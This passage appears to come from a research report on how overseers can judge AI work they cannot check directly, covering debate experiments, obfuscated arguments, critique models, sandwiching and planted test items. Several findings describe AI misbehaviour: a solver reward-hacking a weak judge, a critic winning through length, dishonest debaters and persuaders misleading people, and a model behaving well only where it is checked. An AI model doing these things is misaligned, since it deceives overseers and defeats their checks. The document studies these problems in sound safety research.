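It is less clear whether these models learned to recognise quality or only what journals accept. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a journal's tier is only a proxy for quality. The journals had also judged full papers, including the methods and results missing from the pitches. An editor who assigns many pitches to the wrong tier could therefore still be a good judge of papers. A model might do well by using clues unrelated to merit, such as the topics that a group of journals tends to publish.

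With shortened pitches, the largest trained model, GPT-4.1, still got 49.2% right, so it can't have depended mainly on details of wording. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it probably did depend on them. Another model, trained only on decisions from 2015 to 2020, got 46.7% of the recent papers right, but it put about 50% too many in the top tier. The researchers attribute the excess to journals having become more selective since then. An idea doesn't get worse when a journal starts rejecting more papers, so at least part of what that model learned was the journals' standard at the time.

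The trained models probably learned some of both, since journals select partly for quality. But they would also learn any bias in the selection. A model trained on the journals that accepted the grievance studies papers might learn to reward whatever made those papers acceptable. Separating quality from bias would require an outcome that journals don't control, such as whether a paper's findings replicate.

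### Judging the choice of experiments by results

In machine learning, researchers can get such outcomes quickly by running experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose which experiments to run. On each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data, the model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to design the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

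The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline. If the expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach a given score, the model would need about ten. The size of the lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, but the comparison is demanding because it uses the best human attempt. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled about every 14.6 months.

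These results look far better than those from TASTE, but the tasks are very different. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with precise scores and quick feedback. A model that picks a poor experiment gets the result within hours and can try something else, so good performance may depend less on choosing well at the start than on learning from failures. The models in TASTE had to compare two proposals without seeing results from either.

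The models in rTaste also had to choose before seeing any results, and the evidence of good judgment in those choices was much more limited. Kanke compared each agent's predictions with those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the proposed experiments. The agent could also search the literature and examine the paper's code, but its predictions weren't measurably more accurate.

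The choice of targets also distorts comparisons between the models in rTaste. Among experiments the auditors judged sound, those proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 met their targets 52% of the time, compared with 25% for those proposed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But the GPT models usually set stricter targets, which required even the cautious end of the estimated range to pass the threshold. They also proposed two-thirds of the experiments that reviewers thought went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways. Training a judge to prefer proposals that succeed could therefore teach it to favour easy targets and obvious ideas.

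## Does hearing AI systems argue both sides help a judge who cannot check?

A judge who can't evaluate a piece of work alone might do better with help from a second AI system that is rewarded for finding faults in the work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a method, called debate. It is a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems.

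### Two debaters and a judge

The judge is given a question and two possible answers, and two copies of an AI model each argue for a different one. They usually write their opening arguments at the same time, then read each other's and reply, for a fixed number of rounds. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. If a developer uses debate for training, it rewards the winning debater and penalizes the loser, and the model gradually learns to argue in ways that win.

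Winning a debate is evidence of truth only on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. If so, an opponent can easily refute a false claim, and a model trained to win should learn not to make one. The judge only has to follow the point on which the two sides finally disagree and doesn't need to know the subject. If the assumption is wrong, the same training rewards whichever debater misleads the judge best.

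*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example about a science fiction story in which an alien ship has captured some people. The question is what the ship is most concerned about. One side says it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters, who would want their captives in good condition. The other side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge who has not read the story can probably settle the question from that line.

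Now suppose the question is whether a perfect copy of your brain, made after your death, would be you. The first debater says yes, because the copy would have all your memories and your character. The second points out that somebody could make two copies, and they would be two different people, so they couldn't both be you. The first replies that what matters is whether somebody carries on your memories, which two people could do. The second objects that this abandons the original claim. All four points are reasonable, and the judge has no line to look up that would settle the question. The judge can notice that the first debater has changed position, but the new position might be the right one.

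### The first experiments

The earliest tests used human debaters and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words. One group had only the story, a second also had excerpts that hired writers had chosen to support each answer, and a third had the story, the excerpts and the writers' arguments. The excerpts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

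The debaters in that experiment did not reply to each other, so the same team added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But these judges could search the story themselves, so they may not have needed the debaters much.

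Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, although a chatbot is usually right more than half the time.

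*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a model selected the most persuasive. The researchers also measured how well people did with only the question and the two answers.

| Debaters or adviser | Judges alone | With one adviser | With two debaters |
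|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges did no better when GPT-4 had an opponent, probably because GPT-4 was bad at misleading them. When a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts with human advisers, the judge had failed to get key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it, which an opponent can supply.

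In experiments with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became less accurate as a lone adviser became more persuasive, which is what the experiments on training with human approval would suggest. But with more persuasive debaters, they became more accurate. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because greater persuasiveness helped judges when an opponent could reply.

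Accuracy doesn't show how sure the judges were, so Michael and colleagues also scored them on confidence:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge extended the session. Someone who says 50% immediately scores −1. Someone who is 90% confident scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, before any penalty for time. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, with both GPT-4 conditions near −1.2. So except in the human debates, judges would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start and not listening to anybody.

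### What the hidden text contributes

A judge who hasn't read a story will learn something from anyone who quotes it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy rose from 60% without help to 78% with one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Adding an opponent raised it to 88%, so hearing both sides accounted for 10 of the 28 points gained.

The researchers also tried removing either the quotations or the arguments, again with AI judges. The judges were less accurate with arguments alone than with the usual mixture, and more accurate with quotations alone, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. They expect useful versions of debate to rely on evidence that a judge can verify, such as experimental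 data in physics, but it is hard to say what would serve as that evidence in a dispute about personal identity.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with AI models as both debaters and judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually less capable. On all the tasks, debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on the tasks with a hidden article, and even there, giving the judge the article worked better. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one.

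The researchers' setup also makes consultancy easy to beat. If the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. If the adviser picks its own answer, the same judge will be right as often as the adviser is. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, and judges were more accurate with this adviser than with a debate. However, they believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Debate is therefore most useful when the model is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

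Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helps when the AI critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. We don't know whether AI critics meet that condition in philosophy. A philosopher judging a debate can also read everything the debaters have read, so the closer comparison is with tasks where the judge and debaters share the same information, and debate did little on those tasks.

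### Judges who already have an opinion

The early experiments used obscure science fiction stories, so judges had no strong opinions beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. One claim was that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They talked either to two GPT-4o debaters or to one GPT-4o adviser. The debaters and the adviser all had access to relevant sources.

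| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Their prior beliefs mattered more in consultancy, where the sceptics improved and the mainstream judges got worse. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% still had it at the end. Debate made mainstream judges less likely to abandon a correct answer, which they did in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

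The most recent experiment with human judges gave neither side a source text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50%.

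This is good evidence that debate can change mistaken judges' minds without quotations, but weaker evidence that judges end up knowing the answer. They started below chance, so debates that only confused them into guessing would still have raised accuracy to 50%, about half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final accuracy a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so the judges may still have done no better than chance. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

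Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

### Training with debate

All of these experiments used debate to advise a judge, but Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether they were correct. In one version of the training, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a copy of the stronger model first criticised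 the solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost.

Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the solver was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training with an answer key. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

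But the method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers think this will probably happen by default in debate training. They settled on limits of up to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining some of its points properly. With mathematics, they could see which limits kept the judge accurate, but somebody training a model to debate ethics would have to choose a limit without that information.

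### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate assumes that an honest debater who faces a false argument can find the false step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds an argument with a great many steps, at least one of them false, without knowing which. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error either.

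Suppose one debater claims that a number several hundred digits long has no factors apart from itself and 1. The debater divides all the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. The opponent has run a standard test showing that the number does have other factors, but the test doesn't identify them, and finding them could take longer than anyone has. If only one range contains a factor and the opponent picks a range to challenge at random, the challenge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

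The judge can't side with a debater just for saying "one of these steps must be wrong." A dishonest debater could say that about any long argument, including a sound one. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the related worry that a debate could grow too long or sophisticated for a person to follow.

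In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover breaks its argument for a conclusion into smaller claims. The estimator assigns each claim a probability, without having to identify which one is false. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes and indicates whether the figure should be higher or lower. They repeat this process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

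For the large number, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. If the chances were independent, the probability that all 1,000 ranges were empty would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the estimator can find every step very likely and still doubt the conclusion. The prover gains only by pointing to a range where the estimate is badly wrong, and a dishonest prover knows no more than the estimator about where the factor is.

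An honest prover's sound argument would fail in the same way if it had 1,000 indispensable steps, because small doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true conclusions have "stable" arguments, which still work if the probabilities of the steps are slightly off. That may be true of much science, where several independent lines of evidence often support a result. It is less clear for a philosophical argument that depends on a single chain of reasoning.

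Their result is a mathematical proof, and it also assumes a person can judge the final small claims well enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that people may carry out even a simple check incorrectly, and its guarantees depend on how often they do. In philosophy the problem is more basic. Breaking down the argument about the copied brain would eventually produce a claim such as "whoever has all your memories is you," which is short and easy to understand but is also what the two sides disagree about.

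### Whether two persuasive sides cancel out

AI systems are now better than human experts at persuading people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for charity.

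The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05).

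These listeners heard only one persuader, so the experiments can't show what would have happened if an equally capable AI had argued the other side. A formula that Khan and colleagues use for rating debaters helps to separate the possibilities. Let A be the advantage that a debater gets from arguing for the true answer, measured in the same points as chess ratings. When two equally skilled debaters meet,

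chance that the judge picks the true answer = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

If A is zero, the judge is right 50% of the time. An advantage of 100 points raises that to 64%, and 350 points raises it to 88%. The debaters' general skill isn't in the formula because it cancels out. Making both debaters more persuasive therefore helps the judge only if the true side gains more than the false side.

If the two sides' persuasive skill cancelled out, debate would still stop one eloquent system from talking a judge out of a correct belief, as happened to the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment. But it would leave the judge no better informed. For stories with verified quotations, Khan and colleagues found that the true side's advantage grew as debaters became more skilled. On tasks without a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found an advantage but no clear sign that it grew with skill.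 If listeners respond to true and false claims alike, as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study mostly did, any advantage for the true side has to come from the debaters' replies to each other.

A false claim may take ten words to make and fifty to refute, so a debater who makes many of them can leave the opponent without room to answer. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per turn, and Khan and colleagues limited them to 150, so their experiments are better evidence about short, orderly debates than about what an AI system would write if it could choose the length.

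### Scoring judges without an answer key

Every accuracy figure for debate comes from questions with known answers. Even for the stories, the known answer was just the one the question's author had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues told their participants this, and note that when a question was ambiguous, the debaters ended up arguing about what its author had in mind. In 13% of the debates that judges got wrong, the question rested on a false assumption or the official answer was plainly wrong. Questions about personal identity can't be settled by working out what an author intended. Michael and colleagues also caution that debate might work differently on ethical and political issues.

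A developer could still train models to debate metaphysics, because the reward depends only on which side the judge picks. Win rates would rise, and the arguments would probably get more impressive. Khan and colleagues knew the right answers to their questions, so they could show that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In metaphysics, the developer would see persuasiveness increase but would have to assume that accuracy had increased too.

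Researchers could come somewhat closer to testing this with old scientific disputes that looked philosophical at the time, such as whether light needs a medium to travel through. AI systems could argue both sides, using only what people knew then, to judges who don't know how the dispute ended. Such judges might be hard to find, and the test would include only disputes that evidence eventually settled. Debate might work better on those than on open ones.

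## What can an overseer check when the conclusion cannot be checked?

An overseer who can't tell whether an essay's conclusion is true can still check, for example, whether its author can explain the essay, whether its steps fit together, and how often the judge who approved it also approves nonsense. Debate is one way to collect such indirect evidence, and there are simpler ones. Researchers have tested several of the simpler methods, though mostly on questions with known answers, and others are still only proposals.

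Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A physicist could check a string theory textbook by reading it, but most other people would have to rely on what they know about the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and evidence about the process matters more as the overseer becomes less able to judge the work.

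With AI, evidence about the process is also harder to get. Carlsmith notes that a researcher often has good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but may not have the same reason to trust an AI system. He proposes studying how a system behaves on tasks people can check, and examining its internal workings, to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. For example, a developer might find that a model reliably admits gaps in its mathematical proofs, and hope that it also admits gaps in its ethical arguments. But the model might admit gaps in proofs only because graders catch them there, much as o3's honesty in Højmark and colleagues' tests depended on what its grader rewarded. Carlsmith adds that a model trying to mislead its overseers could behave well on the tasks they can check.

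### Asking the author to explain

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried a direct form of process evaluation on human authors. He picked ten submissions that were about to be rejected without outside review and asked their authors to discuss them. He described the trial on the journal's blog on 16 September. The figures here come from *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 机器之心.

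One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment, so Shah discussed seven papers with their authors. He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about formulas and experimental choices.

| How the authors did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
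| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

The three papers in the last row each had a single author. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several key results stated in its abstract. These numbers don't show how common the problem is among TMLR's authors, because Shah chose the papers informally from those already marked for rejection.

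TMLR rejected all ten papers, including the one whose author had answered every question. Shah had found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions. The author acknowledged the error, and TMLR allowed a corrected version. The interview identified people who couldn't take responsibility for their papers, but finding a well-informed author's mistake took an ordinary reading of the paper.

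The trial took Shah 20 to 25 hours. *greCAPTCHA* (2026), by Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, including Shah, tested an automated version on 31 researchers. An AI model wrote eight questions about one of each researcher's own papers and eight about an unfamiliar one, then graded the answers. The researchers averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. If you picked one test of each kind at random, the one on the researcher's own paper would have the higher score about 90% of the time. A threshold that worked well would still wrongly flag around 20% of real authors.

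One participant had asked an AI to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in their research area, close to the 53.1 they got on their own paper. Payan and colleagues say that passing does not show that authors checked their work or that the work is correct. According to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the journal will use the system from January 2027 to decide whether some submissions go on to full review.

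This kind of test will probably work much less well on AI authors. It works on people because someone who hasn't understood a paper finds it hard to improvise a good explanation of it. A language model can explain a bad argument as fluently as a good one. Suppose 80% of careful human authors pass an interview and only 20% of careless ones do. A careful author is then four times as likely to pass as a careless one. If an AI system passes 95% of the time whether its argument is good or bad, the overseer learns nothing about the argument from a pass. Two authors who had failed Shah's basic questions later sent written answers, which a detection tool classified as entirely AI-written.

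Questioning an AI system may still be useful if it makes definite claims in its answers. As Baez did with the Bogdanovs, the overseer could then use the answers to examine the argument and ignore how confident they sound.

### Breaking the argument into parts

A whole argument may be too hard for one person to judge, but parts of it may be easy. Decomposition means splitting the evaluation into smaller tasks and giving each to a person or a model. For a philosophical essay, one judge could check whether the cited authors hold the views attributed to them, another whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and a third whether the examples fit.

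Judges who look at the parts of an argument separately can miss some mistakes. Take the argument that whatever is natural is good for us, that grief is natural, and that grief is therefore good for us. A judge who sees only the first premise might accept it by taking "natural" to mean suited to the human body, while one who sees only the second might accept it by taking the word to mean normal. The argument fails because the word changes meaning, which only someone comparing the two premises can notice. Judges could check every pair of steps, but an argument with 10 steps has 45 pairs and one with 50 has 1,225, and some mistakes involve three or more steps.

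Carlsmith doubts that decomposition is enough for very hard work. He writes that a large team of ordinary online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the job into many small tasks. He is more hopeful about work at the level of top human experts. There is not yet much evidence that decomposition works for philosophy and strategy, and the overseer would still have to judge the disputed premises.

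### Asking a model for criticism

Another option is to have a model list possible flaws and let a person decide which are real. This is easier than judging the work from scratch if recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested the idea on summaries of stories and articles. Paid raters listed every flaw they could find, and some also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model.

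Raters with this help found about 50% more faults. They also gave lower ratings, so the criticisms may only have made them stricter. To check, the researchers included misleading summaries whose writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The share of the raters' own criticisms that the writers considered valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without). This is good evidence that the raters noticed more, although the number of invalid criticisms must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

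Saunders and colleagues found that their models sometimes showed signs of detecting that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and larger models didn't clearly close this gap. This limit may matter more for difficult work.

Those models are very old, and current ones can criticise research papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews resembled one another much more than human reviews did. One of the scientists thought the AI reviews were very good on technical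 matters but found points in the human ones "that can only come from years of experience."

A reader can often check a criticism, but a reviewer's claim that nothing is missing is much harder to check, as Wentworth pointed out to Carlsmith. That claim is useful only if the overseer knows how often the reviewer misses flaws. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) measures this rate with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set of errors was so easy that models found nearly all of them, and making the errors harder required deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Different models tended to miss different errors, so combining models helped. But the test doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would get a perfect score.

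People who use the same AI critique may also reach more similar judgments. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper based on one AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is far too little to establish an effect, but if shared critiques do make ratings more similar, an overseer could mistake the critic's influence for independent agreement.

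### Did the judge find the real flaw?

A judge who rejects a bad argument for a bad reason, such as its style, may accept the next bad argument because it is better written. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) provides five collections of worked answers in which experts marked the errors or confirmed that there were none. Researchers can use them to test whether a judge, human or AI, notices that an answer is flawed and whether it identifies the right flaw.

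The researchers also measured how well human experts did. In this table, d′ is signal detection theory's measure of discrimination, calculated from the published rates. The Lojban material is about the grammar of an invented language.

| Material | Sound items accepted | Flawed items accepted | d′ | Flaws correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 99% | 2% | 4.4 | not measured |
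| Sentences about Lojban | 99% | 13% | 3.4 | 87% |
| Sentences about law | 96% | 18% | 2.7 | 59% |
| Medical exam answers | 92% | 56% | 1.3 | 34% |

The medical judge, a doctor, accepted 92% of the sound answers, but also accepted more than half of the flawed ones and correctly identified about a third of the errors. Someone who knew only the first figure would have thought the judge excellent. The comparison between fields is unfair to doctors, because Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose medical questions that the model answering them mostly got wrong.

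A study in which expert programmers read explanations of whether a program worked is probably closer to the situation in philosophy. They identified the recorded flaw about 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Readers who know the verdict is wrong can infer that there is a mistake somewhere, but readers who can't check the conclusion don't have that clue. The experts also often disagreed about what was wrong with the second kind of explanation, which may account for some of the difference.

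None of the five collections covers philosophy or strategy, and one that did would be hard to build. The researchers left out sentences their experts disagreed on, about a fifth of the legal ones. In philosophy, the same rule might remove most of the premises that matter. A collection could still include clear mistakes, such as an argument whose key word changes meaning or a reply to a view nobody holds.

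### Letting non-experts supervise and experts score

Sandwiching tests a whole method of oversight. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed it in 2021, suggested choosing a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in when AI systems know more than any human, except that experts can still check how well they did.

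Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), with answer keys in place of the experts. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
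|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, using its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Group vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. The samples were tiny, with four people for each kind of question after the researchers excluded one unusually good participant from each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. One was to ask about each possible answer in a new conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust its replies to fit earlier ones.

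The model's help also raised people's confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the confidence assigned to the group vote was at the maximum the scoring allowed (99%), the vote was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues report that people found the model less useful for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, because it tended to invent things or rely on weak evidence. Newer models are much better, but these interpretive questions are the most like those in philosophy.

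Researchers could run a sandwiching experiment in which students use an AI system to judge philosophy papers and professional philosophers score the students' verdicts. This would show whether the method helps students judge as philosophers do, but not whether it would help the philosophers themselves, because there is no better-informed group to score them.

### Test items in the judge's queue

An overseer can test a judge by mixing pieces of known quality into the judge's ordinary work. Using both good and empty pieces provides the comparison that the hoaxes lacked.

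Suppose a judge reads 1,000 AI-written essays mixed with 50 essays known to be good and 50 known to be empty, all unlabelled. The judge accepts 40 of the good ones (80%) and 15 of the empty ones (30%). This gives a d′ of about 1.4, which means the judge has some ability to tell the two apart, and a c of about −0.16, which means the judge leans slightly toward accepting essays. With 50 empty essays, the 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take more than 300 empty essays.

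The overseer can also use these rates to estimate how many of the other 1,000 essays are good. Say the judge accepts 65% of them. If g is the share that is good,

0.8 × g + 0.3 × (1 − g) = 0.65

which gives g = 0.7. The judge has then accepted 560 good essays and 90 empty ones, so 86% of the accepted essays are good.

This estimate depends heavily on whether the planted essays resemble the real ones. The judge might accept 60% of the AI system's empty essays if they are more convincing than the planted ones. The same 65% acceptance rate would then mean that only 25% of all the essays and 31% of the accepted ones are good. Training the system on the judge's verdicts makes it more likely that its empty essays will be more convincing than the planted ones, so the overseer would have to keep replacing the planted essays with harder ones.

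Getting suitable essays is the main practical difficulty. One way to make a flawed essay is to damage a respected paper, for example by removing a premise its argument needs. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a way to check such changes, used for designs of machine learning experiments. Reviewers see the original and the damaged version side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what was changed and say whether it is a real and important flaw. Essays known to be good are harder to find, because philosophers disagree about which papers succeed and may recognise the famous ones.

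The overseer should also record what judges do after noticing a problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts usually agreed less with the flawed assessments than with the correct ones, but they rarely changed their own ratings. Planting test items is therefore a tested way to measure judges on some kinds of work, but it is only a proposal for philosophical essays and long-term strategies.

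### Predictions that could fail

When nobody can check a claim directly, someone can sometimes check its consequences. Scientists usually work this way, and Carlsmith notes that rival interpretations of an experiment often predict different results in the next one. An overseer could ask an AI system to include such predictions with its argument.

Suppose an AI system advises a newspaper to charge for its website, because regular readers will pay even if casual visitors leave. It may take five years to find out whether the plan succeeds. But the newspaper could introduce the charge in one town and see within months whether regular readers are much more likely to subscribe than casual visitors. A poor result would remove the main reason for the plan. Even after a good result, the plan could still fail for other reasons, such as a competitor offering the same news for free.

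How much an overseer can learn from testing a prediction depends on how likely the prediction would be to succeed if the claim were false. Suppose the regular readers have an 80% chance of subscribing in the predicted numbers if the claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. An overseer who starts out 50% confident in the claim should be 67% confident after a success and 25% confident after a failure. If the chance is 80% either way, the result shouldn't change the overseer's confidence. Overseers should therefore ask for predictions that a critic of the claim would expect to fail. They should also fix the threshold for success in advance, since the choice of target can decide the verdict, as it did in Kanke's experiments.

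Even a fair test may be inconclusive, because a prediction usually depends on other assumptions too. If few regular readers subscribe, the system can attribute that to the price. It may be right, but if it explains away every failure, it is no longer making predictions that could turn out wrong.

### When a claim predicts nothing

Some philosophical claims have no observable consequences. An exact copy of your brain would behave the same way and say the same things about itself whether or not it was you. A survey could show what people believe about such cases, but not whether they are right.

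An overseer can still check whether the claim has a definite meaning. Several people could separately restate it in plain words and name a case that it rules out. If their restatements conflict, or nobody can name a case, the claim is probably vague or empty. This test is only a proposal, and it could wrongly fail difficult work that its readers haven't understood yet.

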